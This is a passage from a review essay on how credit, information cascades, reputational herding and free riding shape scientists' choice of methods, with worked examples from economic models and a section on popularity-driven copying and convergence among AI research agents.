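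Rubin and Schneider find another weakness in how credit reaches the discoverer. They argue that prestige builds up as individual scientists each credit whomever they happen to associate with a discovery, whereas Strevens writes as if the community awards it as a body. For example, in 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in John von Neumann's supposed proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but few people noticed. John Bell found the flaw again in 1964, when physicists were ready to hear about it, and he received the credit.

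They simulated this process in networks of 100 scientists, in which newcomers prefer to form links with people who already have many. Two scientists make the same discovery, the others hear about it through their contacts, and a discoverer wins the prestige if two-thirds of the community credits her. Members of the group that had been in the field longer won 42 per cent of these contests against members of the group that arrived later and lost 17 per cent, and the rest were ties. The model included no prejudice and no difference in ability between the groups.

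Rubin and Schneider then let newcomers choose between the strong and weak methods, starting from the optimal split of 70 and 30. The community quickly moved away from the optimum, and members of each group tended to choose the method that had recently brought credit to people like them. A less established scientist might choose the weaker method because fewer famous people there could overshadow her, and too many people could end up on it. It is hard to tell how much of the movement comes from unequal recognition, because the formula that Rubin and Schneider print for a scientist's prospects does not divide a method's chance of winning by the number of people working on it. The simulation may therefore lack the penalty for crowding that keeps credit seekers near the optimum in other models.

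### Working harder and choosing well

Credit could help science by making people work harder or by directing them to the right methods. Kevin Zollman evaluates both claims with an economic model of scientists' choices in *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science*. He concludes that the desire for credit may increase effort but may also misallocate it between competing programmes. He also compares scientists who want only truth, only credit, or both, and judges those who want both to be the most rational in many situations, though not all.

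The desire for credit could produce both effects. A scientist who cares only that somebody finds the truth gains as much from a colleague's success as from her own, so she has less reason to do the work herself. A credit seeker benefits only if she makes the discovery. But, as in Kitcher's lottery, part of her reward may come at her colleagues' expense, so it can exceed what she contributes.

### Races for different discoveries

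Economists have studied this gap between reward and contribution most closely in patent races. They usually conclude that too many firms enter a race, because each one ignores how much its entry reduces the others' chances. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) instead fix the total number of researchers, so too many in one race means too few in another. Their races are for different discoveries, not between rival methods of making the same one. They assume that the winner captures the discovery's full value to society, so any misallocation comes from competition.

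They begin with two researchers and two problems. In one example, a lone researcher has a 3/8 chance of solving either problem, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance. The second researcher therefore adds only 1/8 if she joins the first, compared with 3/8 if she takes the other problem. From society's point of view, both should work on the more valuable problem only if it is worth at least three times as much as the other.

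Suppose a problem has a 3/8 chance of being solved if one researcher works on it and a 1/2 chance if two do. A researcher competing for credit has a 1/4 chance of winning if she joins her colleague on the better problem, and a 3/8 chance if she works on the other problem alone. She therefore joins her colleague whenever the better problem is worth more than one and a half times as much as the other. If the problems are worth 2 and 1, both researchers choose the better one and the expected value is 1, whereas it would be 1.125 if they split up.

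Uneven competition between the races causes crowding. Hopenhayn and Squintani measure competition by the percentage rise in the chance of a discovery when the number of researchers rises by 1 per cent. If this figure is the same for teams of every size, competition distributes researchers perfectly, because the winner's private reward exceeds her contribution by the same proportion in every race. If the figure falls as teams grow, too many researchers enter the races with the highest returns. It must fall eventually, because the chance of success cannot exceed 100 per cent.

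In the standard model of a race, each researcher has the same constant chance of making the discovery at any moment. Once a problem's value passes a cut-off, the number of researchers it attracts under competition rises linearly with that value, while the optimal number rises only with the value's square root. Measured in the same units, a problem worth nine times the competitive cut-off attracts eight researchers, while a problem worth nine times the optimal cut-off should have two. The optimal cut-off is also lower, so researchers would work on some problems that they ignore under competition. For one family of distributions of problem values, Hopenhayn and Squintani calculate that the optimum would be worth up to about 20 per cent more than the competitive result.

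A problem can have a high return because it is valuable or because it is easy. Suppose the strong and weak methods in Rubin and Schneider's example solved separate problems of equal value. Credit seekers with equal shares would still put 70 people on the easier problem, when 39 would be best, and would make 1.25 discoveries on average instead of about 1.35. Hopenhayn and Squintani, discussing later work by Kangoh Lee, note that a valuable problem can have too few people if it is hard enough.

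### Good problems solved too soon

The distortion can grow when researchers move to new problems after each discovery. Suppose the better problem is now worth 3, the other is worth 1, and the two researchers have two periods. In a single period, working together on the better problem and splitting up both have an expected value of 1.5. Over two periods, splitting up at first is worth 2.55, compared with 2.50 for starting together, because it is more likely to leave the better problem for later, when both researchers can work on it.

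A competitor would still join her colleague on the better problem in the first period. She can expect 1.25 if she does and 0.90 if she does not. If nobody solved the better problem now, it would still have value later, but she would have to share that value with her colleague. With many competitors, her share of it almost disappears.

Hopenhayn and Squintani also model an economy in which new problems keep arriving and researchers incur a cost each time they switch problems. When someone wins a race, everyone else in it has to switch, so a discovery in a crowded race disrupts more people. In equilibrium, researchers crowd onto the better problems until the cost of switching cancels out the extra value of those problems. Research then produces no more value than it would if everyone worked on problems only as valuable as the least valuable one anyone pursues.

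Using estimates of how much patents are worth, they calculate that competition would achieve about 28 per cent of the best possible value when each move costs one million, and about 17 per cent as the cost approaches zero. These are rough figures that depend heavily on the assumptions. For example, in the version of the model with a fixed stock of problems, the inefficiency disappears if moving is free. The calculation shows that the loss could be large, but it doesn't establish how large the loss is in real research.

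They argue that the failure occurs because nobody owns an unsolved problem. An owner hiring researchers would consider how little the last one added and what the problem would be worth if left for later. A patent gives rights only after the problem has been solved, which is too late to prevent the crowding. They think prizes and career concerns in academia plausibly worsen the crowding by drawing researchers to a few high-profile breakthroughs, but they do not test this.

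In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) let the share of a discovery's social value that goes to its inventor vary. Firms in their model race for easy projects of lesser value, but they also take on difficult ones when they can keep more of the value. Competition can therefore make research too cautious or too ambitious. Bryan and Lemus argue that correcting either problem requires policies that account for inventions firms could have made but did not. Patents and prizes usually reward only what somebody has invented, so they may not help.

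### Paying scientists to be mavericks

Heesen argues that extra credit for ambitious work is not a straightforward remedy if competition draws scientists to easy problems. He defines mavericks, or impact-seekers, as scientists who work on high-risk, high-reward projects. Safety-seekers prefer projects that are more likely to succeed but will matter less. In an earlier model by Weisberg and Muldoon, mavericks are instead scientists who avoid approaches that others have already tried.

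A scientist in Heesen's model chooses a probability of success, p, and a level of impact, c. These choices determine her speed, λ, which is the number of projects she can expect to finish in a given time. Credit is proportional to impact, so her expected credit per unit of time is

C = c × p × λ(p, c)

Heesen assumes that increasing impact or the chance of success always reduces speed, that success can never be certain, and that each further improvement reduces speed by at least as much as the one before. Every scientist therefore has exactly one best combination of impact and chance of success, because the logarithm of C, ln c + ln p + ln λ, curves downwards in every direction and so can have only one peak.

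A scientist who wants credit is therefore never free to choose between being a maverick and playing safe. Her skills and knowledge determine how impact, safety and speed trade off for her, and so which choice is better. In Heesen's example, one scientist does best with a 0.52 chance of success and an impact of 0.38, and another with a 0.38 chance and an impact of 0.52. He cites evidence that scientists' productivity is roughly constant over their careers and that their high-impact papers come at random points, which suggests that these individual differences are fairly stable. Nothing ensures that a field has the mix of scientists it needs.

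If a planner made credit proportional to the square of impact, the safer scientist would raise her impact from 0.38 to 0.53, and the more ambitious one from 0.52 to 0.64. Heesen stresses that both move in the same direction, so the reward does not change which scientist is more ambitious. He concludes that this kind of reward cannot produce the right mix if a community needs 60 per cent impact-seekers and only 30 per cent of its members are suited to the role.

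That conclusion depends on judging scientists relative to one another. In Heesen's example, the new reward makes the safer scientist slightly more ambitious than the maverick was before. If a field just needs more work above some level of ambition, extra credit can encourage it. Heesen's argument is stronger where a field needs very different kinds of scientist at the same time, because a reward that makes everyone bolder will also make the careful ones less careful.

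The extra reward can also conflict with the division of labour. Strevens's result that scientists sort themselves well among separate problems requires credit in proportion to impact, and a planner who gives more credit than that to encourage mavericks breaks this condition. Heesen's model cannot show how much harm this would do, because a scientist's expected credit in it does not depend on what others are working on. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, which includes rivals, too many competitors already enter the most rewarding races when the prize equals the value of the discovery. Raising the prize more than proportionally for the most valuable discoveries would draw even more competitors into those races.

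## Can scientists who learn from one another's choices all settle on the wrong method?

In the models so far, a scientist looks at her colleagues' choices mainly to see how crowded each method is. But she may also learn from those choices which method they expect to work, and that gives her a reason to join them. Economists showed in 1992 that a whole community reasoning this way can settle on the wrong method, even if every member is rational, wants only to be right, and has useful evidence of her own.

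*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking that A has a 51 per cent chance of being better. Each then receives a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person can infer that the first tip favoured A. That tip cancels out her own, so she relies on the initial 51 per cent and also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and reasons in the same way. All 100 people eat at A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

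### How a cascade starts

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) independently described the same process. In an information cascade, one person after another rationally ignores their own evidence and copies those who chose before them.

Their basic model also applies to a choice between two research methods. Suppose that only one of the methods, A or B, works, and that each is equally likely to be the one that does. Scientists choose in turn. Each has private evidence, perhaps from a pilot experiment, that points to the working method 70 per cent of the time. Each also sees the earlier choices, but not the evidence behind them, and tosses a coin if the methods look equally good.

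Evidence for A turns up 70 per cent of the time if A works and 30 per cent of the time if B works, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds that A works by 7/3. Evidence for B multiplies those odds by 3/7.

The first scientist follows her own evidence and, say, chooses A. If the second scientist's evidence also favours A, she chooses A too. If it favours B, the odds are even again and she tosses a coin.

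Now suppose that both have chosen A. The third scientist knows that the first had evidence for A, but the second may have had evidence for B and tossed a coin. The probability of seeing two choices of A is

0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595 if A works

0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195 if B works

The odds on A are therefore 0.595 to 0.195, or about 3.05 to 1, a probability of 75.3 per cent. If the third scientist's own evidence favours B, she multiplies these odds by 3/7 and gets 1.31 to 1, or 56.7 per cent, so she still chooses A. Since she would have chosen A whatever her evidence, the fourth scientist learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision, as does everyone after. If the first two had chosen differently, their evidence would have cancelled out and the third would have been in the same position as the first.

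When A is the method that works, the first two scientists start a cascade on A with probability 0.595, start one on B with probability 0.195, and start none with probability 0.21. Each later pair faces the same chances until a cascade begins, so the eventual chance of a wrong cascade is 0.195/(0.595 + 0.195), or 24.7 per cent. It is 19.5 per cent after two scientists, 23.6 after four and 24.5 after six, and it never passes 24.7 however many follow. Only about one community in 2,400 would have no cascade after ten choices. If private evidence is right with probability p, the chance that the cascade is right is

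p(p + 1)/2(1 − p + p²)

A scientist working alone would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, so watching her colleagues helps her slightly. But if a hundred scientists pooled their evidence, most of it would point to the right method more than 99.99 per cent of the time. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) shows that people who see only each other's choices always get less than half of the improvement that seeing all the evidence would bring. In this example they get 18 per cent.

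Copying can also leave the right method untried. In Banerjee's main model, people choose from a continuous range of options, only one of which works, and some people have no evidence. The chance that nobody picks the working option stays above a fixed minimum, however large the population. If people could not see one another's choices, somebody in a large enough population would pick it.

### The value of an unpopular choice

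When the third scientist copies the first two, later scientists can't learn from her evidence. Banerjee calls this the herd externality. If she acted on her own evidence, she would bear the whole risk of being wrong, while much of the benefit would go to people who choose after her.

If scientists who found the methods evenly matched always followed their own evidence instead of tossing a coin, they would be right just as often, but the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 24.7 to 15.5 per cent. Reducing it further would require some scientists to choose the method they thought less likely to work. For example, if scientists kept following their own evidence until one method led by three choices instead of two, the chance would fall to 7.3 per cent. But a scientist with evidence for B who saw A leading by two choices would then have to choose B while believing that A was 70 per cent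 likely to work.

A slightly better-informed leader can make the community worse off. If the first scientist's evidence were right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's 70 per cent, all the others would always defer to her. The community would then be right 71 per cent of the time instead of 75.3. In their review, Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted from most junior to most senior so that the juniors could not simply follow their elders. They also point out that some overconfidence can help, because a scientist who overrates her own evidence is less likely to hide it by copying others.

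Banerjee suggests preventing the first few people from seeing what the others choose. If the first eleven scientists in the example chose this way, a majority would choose the right method 92 per cent of the time, and everyone after them could use that information. However, the early scientists would get no help from one another.

Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, consider a planner who cares about everyone in the queue but gives less weight to those further back. Under a condition on how the strength of private evidence varies, the planner wants each person to lean against the more popular choice. A scientist with moderate doubts about the popular method should take the other one, even though she thinks it somewhat less likely to work. Later scientists can then learn more when someone does choose the popular method, because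 anyone with moderate doubts would have avoided it.

An optimal scheme would reward people whose immediate successor makes the same choice. Citations resemble this reward a little, since scientists earn them when others follow their work. But scientists also cite work for many other reasons, and nobody has set the size of the reward to correct the externality.

The planner would still accept some wrong cascades. In an earlier version of the work, *Informational Herding and Optimal Experimentation*, Smith and Sørensen (2005) found that, unless some people have arbitrarily strong evidence, wrong cascades disappear only in the limit where the planner cares as much about the distant future as about the present. If the planner cares less about the future than that, the expected loss from one more contrary choice eventually outweighs the value of what others are likely to learn from it. Smith and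 Sørensen attribute the remaining errors to the difficulty of expressing detailed evidence through a choice between a few actions, since these errors occur even among people who care about their successors.

### Why sharing a prize weakens cascades

The scientists in these models gain the same amount from a working method however many others use it, whereas in Kitcher's prize lottery they would have to share the gain. Suppose each newcomer expects to share only with the people already using the method. After one choice of A, a second scientist with evidence for B thinks both methods equally likely to work, but she would have B to herself, so she chooses it instead of tossing a coin. After two choices of A, a third scientist with evidence for B gives A a 70 per cent chance of working and B a 30 per cent chance. She expects to gain 0.23 of a prize from A, which she would share with two others,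 and 0.30 from B, which she would have to herself, so she also follows her evidence.

A cascade can still start, but it soon breaks. If the first three scientists all choose A, the fourth and fifth will also choose A, whatever their evidence. The sixth would share the prize for A with five others. If her evidence favors B, she would expect 0.141 from A and 0.155 from B, so she would choose B. Because her choice depends on her evidence, later scientists can again learn from it.

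*Contrarian Motives in Social Learning* (Ivanik and Lukyanov, 2025) studies people who gain by differing from the majority, and names scientific priority races as an application. When someone with no evidence of her own would join the majority, a stronger contrarian motive makes gathering evidence at least as worthwhile as it would be with a weaker one. Competition for credit can therefore counteract this kind of crowding. Scientists who care only about being on the right method are more exposed to it.

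### What scientists can see of each other's evidence

Scientists publish data as well as choices, and this makes cascades less likely to last. Even one published result can break a cascade. After two choices of A in the worked example, a public finding for B as reliable as one scientist's private evidence would reduce the odds on A from 3.05 to 1.31. The next scientist with evidence for B would then act on it. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect in their 1992 paper for private evidence that is right 75 per cent of the time. Without publication, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81 per cent of the time. This rises to 86 per cent if an average of one extra piece of evidence per thousand people becomes public, and to 98 per cent with ten. (Publication helps only if somebody produces the evidence, and scientists who share all their data may still leave the costly experiments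 to others.)

Cascades are more plausible for choices that scientists make before they have results to publish. Banerjee cites academics who work on a "hot" topic as an example of following the crowd, although he offers no data on them. Newcomers can see who is working on a topic years before they can see what those people found. A scientist who considers a method and rejects it may leave no record of her reasons.

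Hiring and refereeing can also hide evidence. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe job candidates who become stars because universities respond to earlier interest from other universities. They also imagine a referee who becomes more inclined to reject a paper after learning that two journals have already rejected it. They expect cascades in the acceptance of theories too, because even physicists cannot check the evidence for every major theory and have to rely on other people's decisions. Similarly, a citation shows that somebody used a paper but not how carefully they checked it.

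Their most detailed scientific example comes from medicine. Surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children without controlled studies to support the operation. In 1938 the rate of tonsil removal was half the national average in some regions of England and three times the average in others. Cascades would produce arbitrary local differences like these, but so might differences in what local hospitals taught. The figures do not show whether individual doctors ignored contrary evidence of their own.

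Choices in the model are also cruder than they often are in practice. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain in their review that cascades generally do not form when people can adjust their actions by small degrees. A scientist who divides her time between two methods could cut the share she gives one of them from 60 to 55 per cent, and colleagues who noticed would learn something about her evidence. They would learn less from her choice between jobs at two laboratories.

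Real scientists don't choose in a single queue either. Eyster and Rabin show that in other arrangements a rational observer may treat some predecessors' choice of an option as evidence against it. Suppose two scientists choose at the same time after seeing what a leader chose, and their actions fully reveal how confident they are. Both actions already reflect the leader's evidence, so an observer who adds up all three scientists' confidence counts that evidence three times. To count it once, she must subtract the leader's confidence from the followers' combined confidence. A scientist who treats ten followers of one famous colleague as ten independent opinions makes a mistake that the rational model rules out.

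### Failing in company

A scientist may copy her colleagues even when she can see all their evidence, because she worries about how others will judge her. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers who care about their reputations may rationally imitate other managers and ignore important private information, even though this is inefficient for society. Oprea's student paper, *How will they fare on "Judgment Day"?*, extends the model to other professions and quotes John Maynard Keynes's remark that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally".

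The mechanism depends on observers treating agreement as a sign of ability. Suppose two scientists choose in turn between methods A and B, and each is equally likely to be able or not. Able scientists all read the evidence the same way and are right 70 per cent of the time, while the others do no better than a coin toss. Observers eventually learn which method worked. If they assume that both scientists followed their own readings, they judge the second scientist as follows.

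| What happened | Chance that the second scientist is able |
|---|---|
| Both were right | 64% |
| Both were wrong | 53% |
| She alone was right | 47% |
| She alone was wrong | 20% |

The second scientist looks better if she fails with the first than if she succeeds alone. Two able scientists would never disagree, so any disagreement means that at least one of them is not able. She therefore does best to match the first scientist's choice, however she reads the evidence. Once observers realise this, they learn nothing from her agreement, and their estimate of the chance that she is able stays at 50 per cent. That is still higher than it would be if she chose differently, provided observers take a different choice as a sign that she read the evidence differently.

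Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, showed that reputational herding does not generally require able people to interpret the evidence the same way. A scientist who wants to appear able wants to be right, and her predecessor's choice is evidence about what is right. She may therefore copy that choice even when her own evidence points elsewhere, as in an ordinary cascade, with reputation as the reward.

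Publishing the evidence can break a cascade among people who only want to be right, but it may not stop reputational herding. A scientist who fears dissenting alone may still conform if her judges see dissent as a sign of poor judgement. Oprea predicts that this fear matters more when the outcome will not be known for a long time. If so, it should affect hiring and grant decisions in slow-moving fields more than races that end in a clear discovery, where the priority rule gives large rewards to a scientist who is right alone. Her argument is theoretical, and she does not test it on scientists.

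### Copying among AI agents

To detect copying, one has to know what people would have chosen without seeing each other's choices, which is rarely possible in working science. Chupilkin (2026), in *Social Influence and the Allocation of Scientific Attention in AI Populations*, used AI agents to make this possible. He gave 1,000 agents, all running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, the titles and abstracts of the 114 regular research articles that the *American Economic Review* published in 2025. Each agent could choose as many papers as it liked to read in full. The agents chose one after another in ten separate communities of 100. In five communities they saw how many earlier agents had picked each paper, and in the other five they saw nothing about earlier choices.

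| | No information about others | Earlier choices visible |
|---|---|---|
| Papers chosen per agent | 17.29 | 14.32 |
| Papers that at least one agent chose, all five communities | 90 | 73 |
| Papers that at least one agent chose, average community | 74.8 | 53.4 |
| Concentration of choices (Gini coefficient, 0 = equal) | 0.753 | 0.844 |

Much of the agreement came from the agents' shared model and instructions rather than from copying. Choices were already highly concentrated among agents that saw no counts, and all 1,000 agents picked one particular paper. The popularity rankings with and without counts were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.953. Seeing the counts mostly strengthened preferences that the agents already had.

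The second experiment separates the effect of visible popularity from those shared preferences. Chupilkin took 20 papers of middling popularity and set up ten pairs of new communities, with ten agents in each community. A random half of the papers started with five selections in one community and none in its partner, and the other half had the reverse. Agents then chose a paper 60 per cent of the time when it had the head start and 14.45 per cent of the time when it did not. The difference was 45.55 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 41.20 to 49.90), and it was positive in all ten pairs. Shared training cannot explain the difference, because the same papers appeared with and without the head start.

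This does not show that the agents were in an information cascade. They were copies of one model reading the same abstracts, so an earlier agent had almost no private evidence for a later one to learn from. Rational agents that knew this should have paid little attention to the counts. The size of the effect suggests that the agents were conforming, or that the model treated the counts as a hint about how to do the task. The contrast between the counts was also stark, with ten papers at five and every other paper at zero. The agents chose reading lists rather than research methods, did not have to spend time reading what they picked, and received no reward for choosing well. The experiment did not test whether a narrower reading list leads to worse research.

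Different AI systems can converge without seeing each other's work. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared research ideas from AI agents with human papers in the same areas. The AI ideas scored 0.554 on their measure of breadth, and the human papers scored 0.599. Ideas from different language models were also less varied than the human papers, at 0.570, so the similarity does not come only from one model repeating itself. Showing agents fewer popularity counts would not remove this kind of similarity.

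In a working research team, it is harder to tell copying from shared preferences. *Athanor* (2026) describes four AI agents working together to improve a language model by further training. Within an hour, all four had chosen the same public collection of reasoning examples as their largest source of training data, and none had run a controlled comparison with another source. They could read one another's files, so they may have copied, but they may also have had the same preferences from the start. One agent later noticed that the whole team depended on that collection and tried two alternatives. It dropped both because they scored lower, so the team's original choice may have been a good one, although nobody had properly tested it when they made it.

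Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, try to prevent early convergence in a population of about ten thousand AI researchers. The agents present their results at periodic conferences instead of sharing them immediately, which gives them time to test different approaches before they see which is ahead. This resembles Banerjee's proposal to hide early choices. When a lead agent turns down a call for research proposals, it must also record its argument against doing the work. The population still converged on one approach to training language models, growing a large model from a smaller one, although the call had not mentioned any technique. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their design with an unorganised group of agents using the same computing power.

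## Why do scientists leave risky exploration to others in Kummerfeld and Zollman's model?

Scientists who publish their evidence are less likely to get stuck in a cascade, but they also give their colleagues less reason to gather their own. Everyone can read the results of a test on an unpopular method, but only the people who ran it lose time they could have spent on a more promising one. Economists call it free riding when people let others do the work of producing information that they can then use. In *Conservatism and the Scientific State of Nature*, Erich Kummerfeld and Kevin Zollman simulated scientists in this position and found that those who follow their own interests explore less than would be best for the community.

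### Slot machines and scientific methods

The simulation is built on a bandit problem, a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs, where people learn about an option only if somebody tries it. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler with two machines wants to play the one that pays better, but she has to play both to find out which that is. Statisticians began working on such problems in the 1950s, partly with medical trials in mind, where a doctor wants to compare two treatments but also to give each patient the one that currently looks better.

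The best strategy can be very hard to calculate, so modellers often use a simple rule called ε-greedy. The agent tracks the average payoff from each option. In each round it chooses the option with the higher average with probability 1 − ε, and the other with probability ε, its exploration rate. With ε at 0.05, it tries the less promising option in about one round in 20. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that such rules can reliably find the best option while spending most of the time on successful choices. Some versions lower ε as evidence accumulates.

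### How a community abandons the better method

In Kummerfeld and Zollman's model, eight agents choose between a safe method, which always yields 0, and a risky one, which is better on average but varies a great deal. The risky method's payoff follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9. All the agents use the ε-greedy rule, and they average each method's payoffs over their own results and those of the agents they are linked to. In a complete network, each agent sees everyone else's results, while in a cycle the agents form a ring and each sees only the results of its two neighbours.

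Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, re-ran the simulation for 1,000 rounds at a time, with each agent applying its chosen method 50 times per round. A single trial of the risky method pays less than 0 about 46 per cent of the time. Averaging 50 trials helps, but the average still has a standard error of

9/√50 = 1.27

which is more than the true mean of 1. The average of a batch therefore falls below zero about 22 per cent of the time, and the better method then looks worse than the safe one.

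An agent with no exploration rate would never find out that it had been unlucky, because once it switches to the safe method, it gets 0 every time and learns nothing more about the risky one. A lucky agent that overrates the risky method, however, keeps using it, and its average falls towards the true value. Even an agent whose first batch is above zero can have a bad run later. If it works alone and never explores, it will give up the better method at some point in about 29 per cent of cases.

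Sharing results can reduce this danger or spread it. If all eight agents start with the risky method and pool their 400 trials, the average falls below zero only 1.3 per cent of the time. But if only one agent tries it at first, the community has just that agent's batch of results to judge it by. A bad batch then deters all eight agents from using the method in a complete network, but only three in a cycle.

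This helps explain why the better network depends on the exploration rate. Rosenstock and colleagues report that the cycle earned more on average when ε was 0.05, and the complete network earned more when ε was 0.35. Agents that rarely explore need some protection from each other's unlucky results. Agents that explore often soon correct their mistakes, so they do better with more data.

### The best rate for one and the best rate for all

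In these comparisons, every agent has the same exploration rate. The free-rider problem appears when each agent chooses its own. A simplified version of the model, with invented numbers, shows how the rate an agent would choose can differ from the shared one.

Suppose eight scientists share all their results and work for 100 rounds. They begin by avoiding the better method because its only batch of results so far averaged just above −2. For simplicity, assume that every later batch averages exactly 1. Two more batches will then bring the method's overall average above zero, and everyone will return to it.

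Suppose one scientist explores at rate e and the other seven at rate ε. Together they try the neglected method e + 7ε times per round, so they need about 2/(e + 7ε) rounds to recover. Until then, the scientist earns an average of e per round, because she gets the payoff of 1 only when she explores. Afterwards she earns 1 − e, because exploring now means going back to the safe method. Over the 100 rounds, her average payoff is

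1 − e − 0.02(1 − 2e)/(e + 7ε)

The community does best if everyone explores 5 per cent of the time. It then returns to the better method after five rounds, and each scientist's average payoff is 0.905. But a scientist who stopped exploring would raise her own payoff to 0.943, while lowering each colleague's to 0.899 and delaying recovery to 5.7 rounds. Her colleagues have the same reason to explore less, and the equilibrium exploration rate is 2 per cent. At that rate, recovery takes 12.5 rounds and everyone's average payoff is 0.86.

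| Scientists sharing results | Best rate for the group | Rate at equilibrium | Payoff at the best rate | Payoff at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.1% | 14.1% | 0.757 | 0.757 |
| 3 | 8.2% | 5.2% | 0.850 | 0.833 |
| 8 | 5.0% | 2.0% | 0.905 | 0.860 |
| 20 | 3.2% | 0.8% | 0.939 | 0.870 |

A scientist with more colleagues should explore less, because the group can divide the work. But she cuts back too far, since she alone bears the losses from her exploring while everyone shares the benefit. At equilibrium, a group of twenty tries the neglected method 0.16 times per round, hardly more than the 0.14 of a scientist working alone. The gap between the group's best possible payoff and what it gets therefore widens as the group grows.

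These rates depend on the invented numbers and are not estimates for real science, or for the full simulation. The direction of the result is the one Kummerfeld and Zollman found. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes exploration as a type of public good, which costs the individual something and benefits the group. (The agents in the simplified version choose a rate once and keep to it. Bolton and Harris found that players who plan ahead also explore less together than they would alone, according to *Social learning via actions in bandit environments* (2022).)

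Free riding can bring a very large advantage when the others keep exploring regardless. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (2018) measures this advantage by regret, the total payoff an agent loses by not always choosing the best option. A free rider can keep its regret below a fixed limit however long the process lasts, even if the best option differs between agents, provided its circumstances are similar enough to the others' for their results to be useful. The others must also keep trying every option, as standard learning rules make them do, so they keep giving up payoff to produce the information that the free rider uses.

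### What exploring costs

In the model, the risky method really is better, so a scientist who tries it while everyone else avoids it earns more than they do, although her evidence suggests that she will earn less. Her losses from exploring come mostly later, because with a fixed exploration rate she keeps returning to the safe method long after the community has learned that the risky one is better. In the example with eight scientists exploring at 5 per cent, 95 of the 100 rounds come after the recovery.

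A scientist who could lower her exploration rate as the evidence improved would avoid much of this loss and have less reason to free ride. But real scientists don't know in advance that the neglected method is better. Most unpromising methods presumably fail, and a scientist who tests one that fails bears the loss immediately, while her colleagues benefit from learning that they can ignore it. Scientists would therefore have a reason to leave exploration to others even without the ε-greedy rule, though the size of the effect depends on that rule.

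### The scientific state of nature

Kummerfeld and Zollman challenge the presumption that science does best in what they call the "scientific state of nature", with no institutional control. They conclude that actively encouraging unpopular, risky science would improve the results in some situations.

Kummerfeld and Zollman oppose the view that Polanyi illustrates with his jigsaw puzzle. Their agents respond to each other's results, as Polanyi's helpers do, but because they can learn from those results, they are tempted to let others do the exploring. Polanyi's helpers have no such temptation, because trying a piece takes almost no effort.

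Scientists in the model don't have to be irrational to leave risky exploration to others. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks argue more generally that rational individuals can form irrational groups, and that irrational individuals can form rational ones. If they are right, advice that is good for each scientist may be bad for science, and showing that scientists make sensible choices is not enough to defend the way they divide their work.

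The simulation is enough to refute a presumption, but it does not show that real scientists explore too little, still less that an institution would do better. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) describes Kummerfeld and Zollman's argument as one of several explanations of why science might be too conservative. It takes others from the philosopher Kyle Stanford, including the influence of funding bodies, peer review and severe competition for academic jobs. If those explanations are correct, some of the institutions that could encourage exploration are discouraging it. Wu and O'Connor suggest that funders could set aside some money for less promising theories, but Kummerfeld and Zollman's model contains no funders, so we can't use it to judge how well they would choose.

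### Payoff and credit

The agents in the model seek payoff from the method they use, not credit. There is no prize for being first, and an agent earns as much from the better method when seven others use it as when none do. Doctors who cared only about curing their own patients would face the same problem. Each would want to know whether an unpopular drug worked, but would prefer that other doctors try it on their patients.

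Applying the result to credit therefore requires a further assumption. Scientists must tend to receive jobs, grants and prizes for successful work, whether or not they were the ones who showed that the method they used was worth using. This is plausible, since a biologist can build a career on a technique that somebody else spent ten years making reliable. To the extent that credit works like this, payoff is a reasonable stand-in for it, and credit seekers have a reason to free ride.

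But credit also differs from payoff in ways that should weaken free riding. Kitcher's lottery gives scientists a reason to leave a crowded method that Kummerfeld and Zollman's agents lack. The priority rule may also reward the explorer herself.

Suppose we add a prize to the simplified version with eight scientists, and it goes to whoever produces the batch that brings the better method back. Each scientist's chance of winning is then her share of the exploring. A prize equal to 36 rounds of payoff from the better method would raise the equilibrium exploration rate from 2 per cent to the optimal 5 per cent. A prize twice as large would raise it past the optimum, to 8.7 per cent, but the average payoff excluding the prize would still be 0.889, compared with 0.86 when there is no prize.

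Scientists in the model under-explore because they are self-interested and can learn from each other's results, and the right kind of credit would reduce the problem. But the priority rule rewards discoveries, and a failed test of a long shot can also be useful to everyone. The simplified version avoids this difficulty because the neglected method always turns out to be good, so somebody always wins the prize. In practice, a scientist who spends three years showing that a method does not work may save her colleagues a great deal of time and get very little credit. Credit seekers would therefore still leave many of the riskiest tests to someone else, even in a field that rewards discoverers generously.

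### Transient diversity and the ulcer case

In Zollman's earlier models, communities abandon good methods without any free riding. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Zollman 2007) uses agents who always choose the method they think is better, so their exploration rate is zero. The agents know that one method succeeds half the time. The other succeeds with probability 0.501, but they think it might be 0.499. They start with random beliefs, run 1,000 trials each round, and use Bayes' rule to update on their own results and their neighbours'.

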